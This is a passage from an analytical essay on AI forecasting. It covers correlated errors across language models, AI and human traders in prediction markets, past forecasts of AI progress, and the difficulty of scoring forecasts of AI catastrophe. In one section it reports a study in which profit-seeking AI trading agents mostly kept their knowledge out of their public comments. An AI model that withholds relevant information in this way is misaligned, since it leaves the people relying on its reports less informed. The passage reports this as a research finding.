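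Hanson's rule gives people no reward for repeating the AI's number, which should encourage them to look for errors. But they still see the number before they decide, and no one has directly tested whether the rule reduces anchoring.

Private forecasts aren't fully independent either if people consult chatbots at home. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd moved toward the forecasts that language models later gave, but only because both were closer to the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro found no significant pull. At the top of the 95% confidence interval, a gap of ten percentage points between the crowd and the models would have moved the crowd by 0.7 points. But most of the crowd's forecasts after the launch came from early 2023, when chatbots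 were new and forecast badly, so the pull could be much stronger now.

An operator could measure *w*, the weight participants give the AI's forecast, by randomly showing half of them the forecast before they answer and the other half only afterwards. Suppose the AI forecasts 10% on the cyberattack question, the first half average 15% and the second half average 20%. The AI's forecast moved the first half five of the ten points between 20% and 10%, so *w* is 0.5. The operator could estimate this as soon as the forecasts came in, but comparing the two groups' accuracy would take longer. If the true probability were 20% on every question like this, about 1,000 questions would have to resolve before the second half's advantage in accuracy was two standard errors above zero.

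## Can a crowd of AI systems do the correcting?

People are slow and expensive, and they may stay too close to an AI's forecast once they have seen it. Other AI systems could check every question cheaply, including the ones that interest nobody. Whether they would improve the first forecast depends mostly on whether they make different mistakes from the AI that posted it.

### What similar forecasters add

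Suppose that *n* forecasters are equally good. Their errors average zero and have variance *V*, and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average error contains *n* terms of *V* and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rV*, all divided by *n*². This simplifies to:

Error variance of the average = *V* × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

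With ten forecasters:

If *r* = 0.2: *V* × (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 0.28*V*

If *r* = 0.8: *V* × (0.8 + 0.2/10) = 0.82*V*

If each forecaster is typically off by 10 percentage points, the average of ten forecasters is off by 5.3 points when the correlation between their errors is 0.2, and by 9.1 points when it is 0.8. With a correlation of 0.8, even the average of a thousand forecasters would be off by 8.9 points. These figures assume that all the forecasters are equally skilled. Adding weaker forecasters can make the average worse. In Metaculus' tournaments, teams of 30 or more bots did worse than the ten best.

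Adding one forecaster who errs differently reduces error far more than adding another thousand copies of an AI system. Suppose that ten AI systems and one person each have an error variance of *V*, and that the systems' errors have a correlation of 0.8 with each other but none with the person's. The average of the ten systems has an error variance of 0.82*V*. Including the person with 45% of the weight lowers this to 0.45*V*. A plain average of all eleven gives the person 9% of the weight and lowers it only to 0.69*V*.

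Spiro estimated *r* by asking models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so the errors include luck that no forecaster could avoid. If every event has a 20% chance of happening and two forecasters are independently off by ten points, their errors under this definition still have a correlation of 0.16/(0.16 + 0.01) = 0.94.

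The Metaculus crowd's Brier score on the same questions gives a rough limit on how much of the models' error was luck. It was 0.084, so luck can explain at most about half of the models' average squared error of 0.175. Removing that much error lowers the correlation to roughly 0.5, and the true figure is probably between 0.5 and 0.77. At 0.5, ten models are equivalent to about 1.8 independent forecasters. Some of the remaining correlation comes from the models lacking recent news, since they did no research.

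### How alike the mistakes are

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran markets in which every trader was a copy of the same small language model. The copies traded through an automated market maker on two-option trivia questions, many about common misconceptions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The ten-copy market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for one copy alone. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% whether the market had five traders or forty.

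The correlation between models from different companies was 0.40, so ten models with that correlation would be worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. Part of the similarity comes from preference training, in which a developer adjusts a model toward answers that people or other models prefer. In one larger model, this step raised the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75, but it also raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1%, so an operator would be unlikely to give it up.

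Trivia differs from forecasting, but other tests gave similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In one set of tests, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a direct link between the models. If this pattern continues, AI systems may become less useful for checking one another as they become more accurate.

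Checking one model with another from a different family helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models both accept a false statement, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose slightly. Even if their errors are unrelated, two models that each accept 20% of false statements will both accept 4% of them. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a panel of nine leading models whose verdicts contained about as much information as two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44.

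### Fifteen models against a market

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, averaged the forecasts of 15 models on 208 questions from Manifold. The average had a Brier score of 0.266, which is worse than the 0.250 that answering 50% to every question would have scored. Manifold's prices in August 2025, when the most recent model's training data ended, scored 0.132.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because they could not search the web and most had training data that ended well before August 2025. But some models' training data probably included the answers to older questions. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, the models' average forecast scored 0.313.

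This seems to contradict *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), in which Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the median forecasts of 12 models and 925 people. Douven points out that the human crowds were very different. The 925 people were mostly amateurs forecasting questions set by a tournament, at one point in time and without reacting to one another. Manifold's traders choose questions they know something about, see what others have bet, and keep trading as news arrives. Each question in Douven's sample had at least 75 traders. The earlier study also had only 31 questions, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

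Douven then trained two programs to combine the 15 forecasts. The better one scored 0.241 on the 94 newer questions, ahead of every individual model. It tended to give more weight to models whose errors were more independent, not to the more accurate ones, although 15 models are too few to be sure of this. Much of the gain may come from making the forecasts less extreme, since the models had been badly overconfident and almost anything that pulled them toward 50% would have helped. A formula that uses only two of the models, and can't produce a forecast below 27% or above 73%, scored 0.243.

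### Where useful differences come from

Training is one source of diversity. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, gave five models the same research on 113 Metaculus questions and tried 101 ways of choosing five forecasts from them. The best combination included two forecasts from a model that their company, Mantic, had trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

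Removing Grok 4 lowered the best team's score the most, by 1.7 points, even though Grok 4 ranked only third when it forecast alone. On this scale, answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the two forecast so similarly. These differences are small, and picking the best of 101 teams after seeing the results makes the winner look better than it is.

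Varying the instructions can also help. When Begin and colleagues told ten copies of a model to play different roles, such as a sceptic or a domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy.

Having different errors from other models doesn't make a forecaster useful if it is usually wrong. In *TimeSeek* (2026), the model with the least correlated errors did badly even on toss-up questions, where seven of the ten models beat the market. The results also suggest that AI corrections are most useful when the market is uncertain. When Claude disagreed with the market by more than 20 points, it did better than the market in 81% of cases if the price was near 50%, but in only 20% if the market was nearly certain. This is discouraging for questions about AI disasters, where most prices should be low.

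Giving agents different data is probably the most promising option, since missing facts seem to cause most of the error in AI forecasts. On the cyberattack question, an operator could give one agent an insurer's claims records and another a security firm's reports on malware. Ten agents that all search the same news sites will mostly find the same articles.

### Agents that each know part of the answer

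In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested whether AI systems can combine separate pieces of information by trading. The test used 4,076 small markets, each with three agents trading on whether an invented company's profits would exceed a million. The answer depended on three facts, such as whether sales in a certain country had exceeded a million. No agent knew all three facts, but the three agents together always did. They took turns trading through an automated market maker with the logarithmic rule. Ostrovsky's theorem applies to all four versions of the test, so fully rational traders would eventually have reached the right price in each.

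The table gives the share of markets whose final price was within ten cents of the right one. The January teams are the four most capable of twelve and used models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The April teams used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Version | The answer is yes if | What the agents knew | January | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two facts are true | One fact each, all true | 66.0% | 80.6% |
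| Medium | All three are true | One fact each, the third one false | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | All three are true | One fact each, all true | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | Exactly two are true | Two facts each, all true | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the medium version, the third agent knows that its own fact is false, which settles the question whatever the other agents did. In the hard version, it has to learn about the other agents' facts from the price. The first agent should move the price to 25%, and the second, seeing this, should move it to 50%. The third can then infer that both of the other facts are true and move the price to 100%.

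The very hard version requires agents to learn from a price that doesn't move. Each agent knows two of the three facts. All three are true, so the answer is no, but an agent that sees two true facts can only say 50%. If the second and third facts were both false, the first agent would know the answer was no and push the price to zero. It leaves the price at 50%, so at least one of those facts must be true. If the third fact were false, the second agent could now work out the answer. It also leaves the price at 50%, so the third agent can infer that the third fact is true.

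The April teams rarely managed this, and two thirds of their markets ended near 50%. But they made fewer confident mistakes. About 10% of their very hard markets ended close to the wrong answer, compared with 30% for all twelve January teams. People also tend to fail puzzles that require more than two steps of reasoning about what others know.

Galanis opened the markets at 30, 50 or 70 cents, and on average the opening price made little difference to the final price. This is mildly encouraging for a proposal in which the first forecast may be poor. But in the very hard version, the worst markets did even worse when they opened closer to the truth. This is hard to explain and may be chance.

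Letting the agents post public comments didn't help either, though they could have solved any version by honestly stating what they knew. They mostly kept quiet, and their public comments averaged 40 words, compared with 84 for their private notes. This isn't surprising, because Galanis had told them to maximise their own profits. But an operator who runs all the agents doesn't need to make them compete and can give all their evidence to one model instead. A market is worth the trouble when the information belongs to people or companies who won't share it for free.

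### People and software in one market

*Artificial prediction markets present a novel opportunity for human-AI collaboration* (Chakravorti, Singh and colleagues, 2023) proposed letting people trade alongside software agents on whether scientific findings will replicate. The agents judge a paper by features such as its statistics and its authors' records, and don't trade if it is too unlike the papers they learned from. An earlier market with only such agents judged only about a third of the findings it was given, and was right about 89% of those. People could trade on the findings the agents skip. The researchers tested the idea only in simulations, replacing people with programs that were always right, always wrong or random.

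The live experiment took place in April 2023, with 97 researchers trading on 30 findings. Chakravorti and colleagues reported the results in 2026. The table shows the average gap between the final price and the outcome, so lower is better. A price of 50 cents on everything would score 0.500. The fields where adding people helped most come first.

| Field | Agents alone | Agents and people | People alone |
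|---|---|---|---|
| Political science | 0.480 | 0.386 | Not tested |
| Sociology | 0.472 | 0.424 | 0.536 |
| Economics | 0.452 | 0.411 | 0.414 |
| Psychology | 0.528 | 0.523 | 0.378 |
| Education | 0.458 | 0.488 | Not tested |
| Marketing | 0.430 | 0.490 | Not tested |

Overall, adding people improved the forecasts very little. Based on final prices, the Brier score was 0.249 for the agents alone and 0.246 for the mixed markets, both barely better than the 0.250 for always answering 50%. On the 15 findings that people also judged without agents, the people scored 0.244, the mixed markets 0.258 and the agents 0.262.

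The agents were poor first forecasters. They gave every finding a 61% to 76% chance of replicating, although only 17 of the 30 did, so they barely distinguished the findings that replicated from those that didn't. People's corrections sometimes didn't go far enough. For one psychology finding that failed to replicate, the agents' price was 71 cents and the mixed market's was 57, while people trading alone priced it at 17. For a sociology finding that did replicate, people alone set a price of 23 cents and the mixed market set one of 77, so the agents may have prevented a mistake.

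This is the closest existing trial of people correcting machine forecasts by trading, but the forecasting models were much simpler than today's language models. A model that had read the papers might have left people fewer errors to correct.

### What AI traders have earned

AI systems already trade with real money on Kalshi and Polymarket, so their operators have a stake in being right. But the most impressive profits are known only from what the operators say. The founder who told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi would have had to double his money nearly sixteen times, or about once every two weeks. Another founder claimed to have beaten the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander believes both of them but gives no trading records. Gu and colleagues published the results of their own pilot, but it made only $161.

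The first founder doubted he could repeat the feat. He said his AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi, and that people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest. If so, AI traders are already correcting many prices, but they will mostly remove the errors that all their models can detect. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites stock-market evidence that trading in hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch, as would be expected if many traders relied on the same models.

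AI makes checking much cheaper. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast, which took five minutes, of whether the US rate of colds and other respiratory infections would halve by 2040. In the earlier example, a sponsor had to set *b* to about $9,000 for a $20 check to pay for itself. For an $8 check, about $3,600 would be enough. But this assumes that the checker would notice the error, and a system built on the same model as the first forecaster might well miss it.

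Alexander's forecast came from the company FutureSearch, whose AI put the chance at 7%. A rival company's AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The human's agreement is probably more reassuring than the rival AI's, since the two AI systems may have relied on similar models and read the same pages. If AI traders share an error, they will bet on it, so a person who knows better can make more money by correcting it than they could in a market with no other traders.

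## How well have AI systems, experts and crowds forecast AI itself?

Since 2022, AI experts, superforecasters, the public and, more recently, AI systems have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Suppose an AI forecasts that next year's best score on a test will be 30%, people raise the forecast to 35%, and the score turns out to be 90%. Their correction removed only a twelfth of the error.

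### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has regularly asked computer scientists, industry professionals, economists and policy researchers to forecast AI. It puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's early forecasts predicted far less than AI company leaders were warning about.

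Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared these and other forecasts with what had happened by October. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. The table adds medians from two of the Forecasting Research Institute's reports on the panel, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

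| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | Experts: 14%; Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
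| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most of the panel's other members, but still got FrontierMath badly wrong. One reason is that Todd expected progress halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. Another is that Todd thought of progress in percentage points. A score that rises from 2% to 4% in six months will reach 12% two years later if it keeps gaining two points every six months, but 64% if it keeps doubling.

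Some of these misses are smaller than they look. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro had only 15 problems at a time. The experts' forecast of 14% therefore meant about two problems solved, and GPT-5.2 solved five (33%) soon after the survey closed. The forecasts of task length may also turn out too low by only a few hours, but they quickly went out of date. The panel made them between 20 April and 11 May, when the longest such tasks on record took an hour and a half. That record had doubled before the survey closed.

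Superforecasters have since become at least as bullish about AI progress as the experts. In the spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037. Superforecasters may still expect progress too late. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, earlier in the year they expected AI to beat the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, the earliest date any group gave. By July, the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on the benchmark.

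### People who made different mistakes

Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Events have also moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates dramatically. Both sets of predictions erred in the opposite direction from the panel's, which makes them useful for correction. But company leaders profit from excitement about AI, and their public statements are vaguer than the panel's forecasts, so their accuracy is harder to judge.

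One crowd did forecast benchmarks well. In a survey analysed by the research group Epoch AI, 421 people forecast AI progress over 2025. They expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 40% by the end of the year, and it reached 40.7%. They were also nearly right on a test of open-ended machine learning problems, but on a test of cybersecurity skills they expected 62% and AI reached 82%. Some had assumed that companies wouldn't want to publish high scores on hacking.

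This crowd expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath a year before Todd expected 32%, though an operator might have hesitated to invite them. Most had been recruited through a newsletter and posts on X, and most of those with AI experience had five years or less. Half expected AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters put the chance that such AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction, above 10%.

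Their errors were larger outside benchmarks. They forecast combined revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on benchmarks as the rest, so an operator couldn't have picked the best forecasters by asking for their timelines.

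### The Millennium Prize problems

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous math problems, each with a $1 million prize. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved one. AI solved another in September, as Todd notes, and a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November.

Few people had expected this so soon. According to Todd, the median researcher in a December 2024 survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, expected AI to first solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. That forecast was nearly three decades too pessimistic, although people often suspect AI researchers of being too optimistic about their field, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists as a possible bias of expert surveys.

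In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts, superforecasters and the public for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist in solving one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the three groups gave similar answers. Many who gave low forecasts pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That is about 4% a year, and the last column below shows the chance of another solution at that rate.

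| By the end of | Median expert | Chance at the historical rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 9% |
| 2030 | 20% | 19% |
| 2040 | 60% | 46% |

The median expert's forecast up to 2030 was about what one would expect if AI only helped solve problems that mathematicians were going to solve anyway. This may be a coincidence, since people like round numbers. But base rates work well on most forecasting questions, and a good forecaster would have been reluctant to abandon this base rate.

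Some panelists gave low forecasts because the rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award of a prize. If an official "yes" requires the award, the 2027 question could resolve "no" even if a solution has been published.

The experts also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. A median gives the first group no extra weight for being confident. Under Hanson's rule with *b* = $100, one of them could have moved the forecast from 20% to 50%, earning $92 if the answer is yes and losing $47 if it is no. A market might therefore have forecast better than the panel, though the sceptics could have bet too.

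Alexander reports that as late as the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. AI did solve one. A single miss could be bad luck, but this outcome was ten times as likely if the right forecast was 50%. Since the people and the AI systems were equally far off, neither could have corrected the other. AI systems read what people write about AI, including their forecasts, so it isn't surprising that they make similar mistakes.

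Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when an AI solved a Millennium problem. Aaronson complains that people now respond to each such result by denying that they ever doubted it. Such denials are harder to make when people's earlier forecasts are on record.

### Is AI a special case?

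The longest record of resolved forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
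|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the superforecasters had gone first and the experts had corrected them, the Brier score would have improved from 0.82 to 0.58, treating each row as a yes-or-no question. That is a large gain, but 0.58 is still far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. AI did better than expected on all four questions, so the comparison necessarily favors forecasters who expected more progress.

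The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. So these forecasters didn't underestimate new technology in general. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better forecasts on AI may owe more to general optimism about technology than to knowledge of AI. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

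Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a rule that just extended past trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat the rule. An operator could run such a rule alongside the AI and ask people to explain any forecast that departs from it. The rule would need to extend the right kind of trend, as Todd's example of adding and doubling shows.

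Alexander notes that some experts deny there is anything special about AI. One reason to take them seriously is that the questions aren't independent. Suppose progress has a 20% chance of speeding up, and the answers to ten benchmark questions depend on whether it does. Forecasters who correctly give that 20% chance will still be wrong about all ten in the same direction one time in five. The errors in the 2022 tournament and those in LEAP cover two mostly separate periods. If each period's surprise had a one-in-four chance, both would happen one time in sixteen, which is suspicious but not conclusive.

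Forecasters' revisions add to the suspicion. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters also raised their forecasts of how much AI will change society by 2040. A revision, like a move in betting odds, shouldn't help predict the next one. So far, though, upward revisions have tended to follow one another, although there have been few of them.

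Forecasts of AI's economic effects have held up much better. Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, says they were right. A superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. With driverless cars, for example, capabilities build up quickly, but companies then have to expand city by city and satisfy one regulator after another.

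### Markets and AI systems on the same questions

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of LEAP or the 2022 tournament with a market or an AI system on the same questions about AI. The closest crowd forecast is Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), whose median in June 2026 was December 2035. But it had only 17 forecasters. It also requires an AI to solve the problem independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result, while LEAP also counts substantial help from an AI.

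Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* is a play-money market on the hardest FrontierMath problems. In February 2026 its prices implied a median score of about 64% by the end of the year. Todd's 32% was an earlier forecast for a different set of problems, so the gap between the two forecasts is weak evidence about markets.

Older data should allow a proper comparison. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, and a second platform, Hypermind, ran the same questions in parallel. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored only the Metaculus forecasts.

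### Capability and harm

Very few resolved questions are about harm. The RAND and Metaculus questions on AI cyberattacks both resolved "no", so nobody underestimated the danger in those two cases.

The survey for 2025 came closest to asking about larger-scale danger when it asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. These ratings reflect what the company believes its models could do, not whether anyone has suffered harm. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and both ratings rose. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also rose, though the median forecast was only 30%. According to Epoch AI, many forecasters hadn't expected AI to give useful help to people with only basic training. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI stopped rating that risk.

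People have underestimated AI capability, but that alone doesn't justify raising every forecast of harm. Suppose that the 10% on the cyberattack question is a 40% chance that AI becomes capable enough in time, multiplied by a 25% chance that a documented billion-dollar loss then follows. If the 40% should have been 80%, the forecast should double to 20%. But if companies respond to more capable AI by improving their security, and the 25% should also have been 12.5%, the forecast should stay at 10%. An operator who asked for the two probabilities separately could correct only the one with a known bias.

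The 2022 tournament also tested whether argument could bring forecasts of harm from AI closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes how experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other from June to October. Their arguments barely narrowed the gap between the two groups. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki.

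The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on extinction, though it had hoped such accuracy would show which side to believe. An operator therefore can't settle the dispute by giving more weight to whoever forecast benchmarks best. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and most of those on AI are again about capability and the economy.

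## How can a forecast of AI catastrophe be scored or paid?

Experts and superforecasters can't settle their disagreement about human extinction from AI with an ordinary bet, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings if extinction happened.

### A bet without a winner

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI causes human extinction by 2040. Nobody could spend a "yes" payout, so a trader who only wants money should sell "yes" at any price above zero. "No" pays $1 in every future in which its owner is alive, so it is a kind of bond. Its price depends on interest rates and would be the same whether the risk of extinction was 0.1% or 50%. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists contracts of this type on Manifold, and a commenter notes that they are in effect polls weighted by play money.

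Scoring has the same problem. If anyone is alive to calculate a score, the catastrophe didn't happen, so a forecast of 0% always scores best.

Some people have got around this by paying the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. According to Caplan, in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. If Yudkowsky could earn a return of *r* a year above inflation, he breaks even when the chance of doom, *p*, satisfies:

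100 × (1 + *r*)¹³ = 200 × (1 − *p*)

At 2% a year, *p* is 35%, and at 5% it is 6%. Working out a probability from this bet therefore requires knowing how much Yudkowsky values having the money early. Shorter bets are easier to interpret. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan describes paying Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500 due in less than four years. Over four years, the same two rates give *p* values of 46% and 39%.

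Even then, the terms show only that one person's estimate is above a certain level and the other's is below it. Colbourn also made a €10,000 bet, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Colbourn put the chance of doom at about 90% if human-level AI arrives, and the opponent put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million, so almost any odds would have suited them both.

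An exchange can't easily offer such bets, because they are unsecured loans. The borrower expects the world to end, and the lender has to trust them to keep enough money to repay the loan. If the exchange held that money as security, the borrower couldn't spend it and would gain nothing from the bet.

### What waiting costs

Disasters that leave survivors can pay a winner, but traders may have to wait years. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI causes a certain disaster within ten years, the true chance is 5%, and a savings account pays 4% a year. Someone who sells "yes" at a price of *P* has to put up 1 − *P*, and gets $1 back with a probability of 95%. This beats the savings account only if:

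0.95 > (1 − *P*) × 1.04¹⁰

*P* > 1 − 0.95/1.480 = 0.358, or about 36%

Buying "yes" is worthwhile only below 0.05/1.480, or 3.4 cents. At any price in between, a trader who knows the chance is 5% has no worthwhile trade.

| Years until the contract settles | Buying "yes" pays below | Selling "yes" pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 21.9% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 35.8% |
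| 20 | 2.3% | 56.6% |

The cost of tying up money falls mostly on people who think a forecast of disaster is too high. On an automated market maker with *b* = $100, lowering an AI's forecast from 10% to 5% ties up $69.31 to gain at most $5.41. Over ten years, the $69.31 would have earned $33 in interest. Raising a forecast from 5% to 10% ties up only $5.41. If an AI's first forecast of a distant disaster is too high, it could therefore stay too high even if every trader knows it.

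Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, reviews the earlier evidence. Werner Antweiler showed in 2012 that the cost of locking up money pushes prices toward 50%. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen then found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points on the exchange Intrade, in markets with more than 100 days to run. But some of that bias may arise because distant events are harder to forecast.

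Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on open positions, at 3.25% and 4% when Maresca wrote. They began too recently for anyone to measure the effect on long-running questions, so Maresca simulated it. In each of 400 markets, ten traders run by GPT-5.2 received clues about an event whose true chance was either 5% or 95%. Each market settled in four days or two years, and either paid interest or didn't.

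| Settlement | Average error of final price | Share of wealth in the market |
|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.0 points | 75% |
| Two years, no interest | 2.8 points | 17% |
| Two years, with interest | 2.1 points | 62% |

The long wait drove away most of the money but added less than a point to the error, whereas it added about 6 points in a version of Antweiler's model. Paying interest removed most of the added error. These results are encouraging, but Maresca had dropped cautious traders after pilot runs because they rarely took part. The traders also got their information for free, while real traders have to decide whether a ten-year question is worth researching.

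Interest also solves the problem only for traders who would otherwise keep their money in savings. If a trader expects 10% a year from shares and the venue pays 4%, selling "yes" on the ten-year contract is worthwhile only once its price reaches about 46%.

### How slowly rare events teach

Forecasters can also be hard to tell apart after their questions resolve. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to every event in a set of rare AI accidents, another gives 3%, and 1% is right. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. The better forecaster's advantage on one question is:

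If the accident happens: ln(0.01/0.03) = −1.099

If it does not: ln(0.99/0.97) = 0.0204

On average: 0.01 × (−1.099) + 0.99 × 0.0204 = 0.0092

Standard deviation: √(0.01 × 0.99) × (1.099 + 0.0204) = 0.111

For the average advantage to be two standard errors above zero, the number of independent questions has to be:

*n* = (2 × 0.111/0.0092)² ≈ 580

If 3% is right instead, it takes about 840. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, around 100 ordinary questions are enough to tell consistently accurate people from lucky ones.

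Real disagreements can be even harder to resolve. Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centres. One said 1% and the other 2.2%. If 1% is right, showing which forecaster is better would take about 1,450 independent questions of this kind.

Large test sets don't help much if they contain mostly ordinary questions. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,417 past questions for *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, which can detect a difference of 0.004 in the Brier score. But if the right probability is 1%, a forecast of 3% scores only 0.0004 worse on average, a tenth of that difference. Questions about the distant future also take longer to score. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far on ForecastBench are mostly those with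 the shortest horizons.

AI accidents aren't independent either. If one widely used model causes twenty accidents in a month, they provide much less evidence than twenty unrelated ones.

### When a forecast changes what happens

A good forecast of danger can look wrong because people acted on it and prevented the danger. Suppose a bank regulator will order emergency repairs to banking software if the published forecast on the cyberattack question goes above 15%, and the repairs would cut the chance of an attack from 20% to 5%. No published forecast can then be accurate. A forecast of 20% would be too high, because the regulator would order the repairs and the chance would fall to 5%. A forecast of 5% would be too low, because the regulator wouldn't order them and the chance would stay at 20%.

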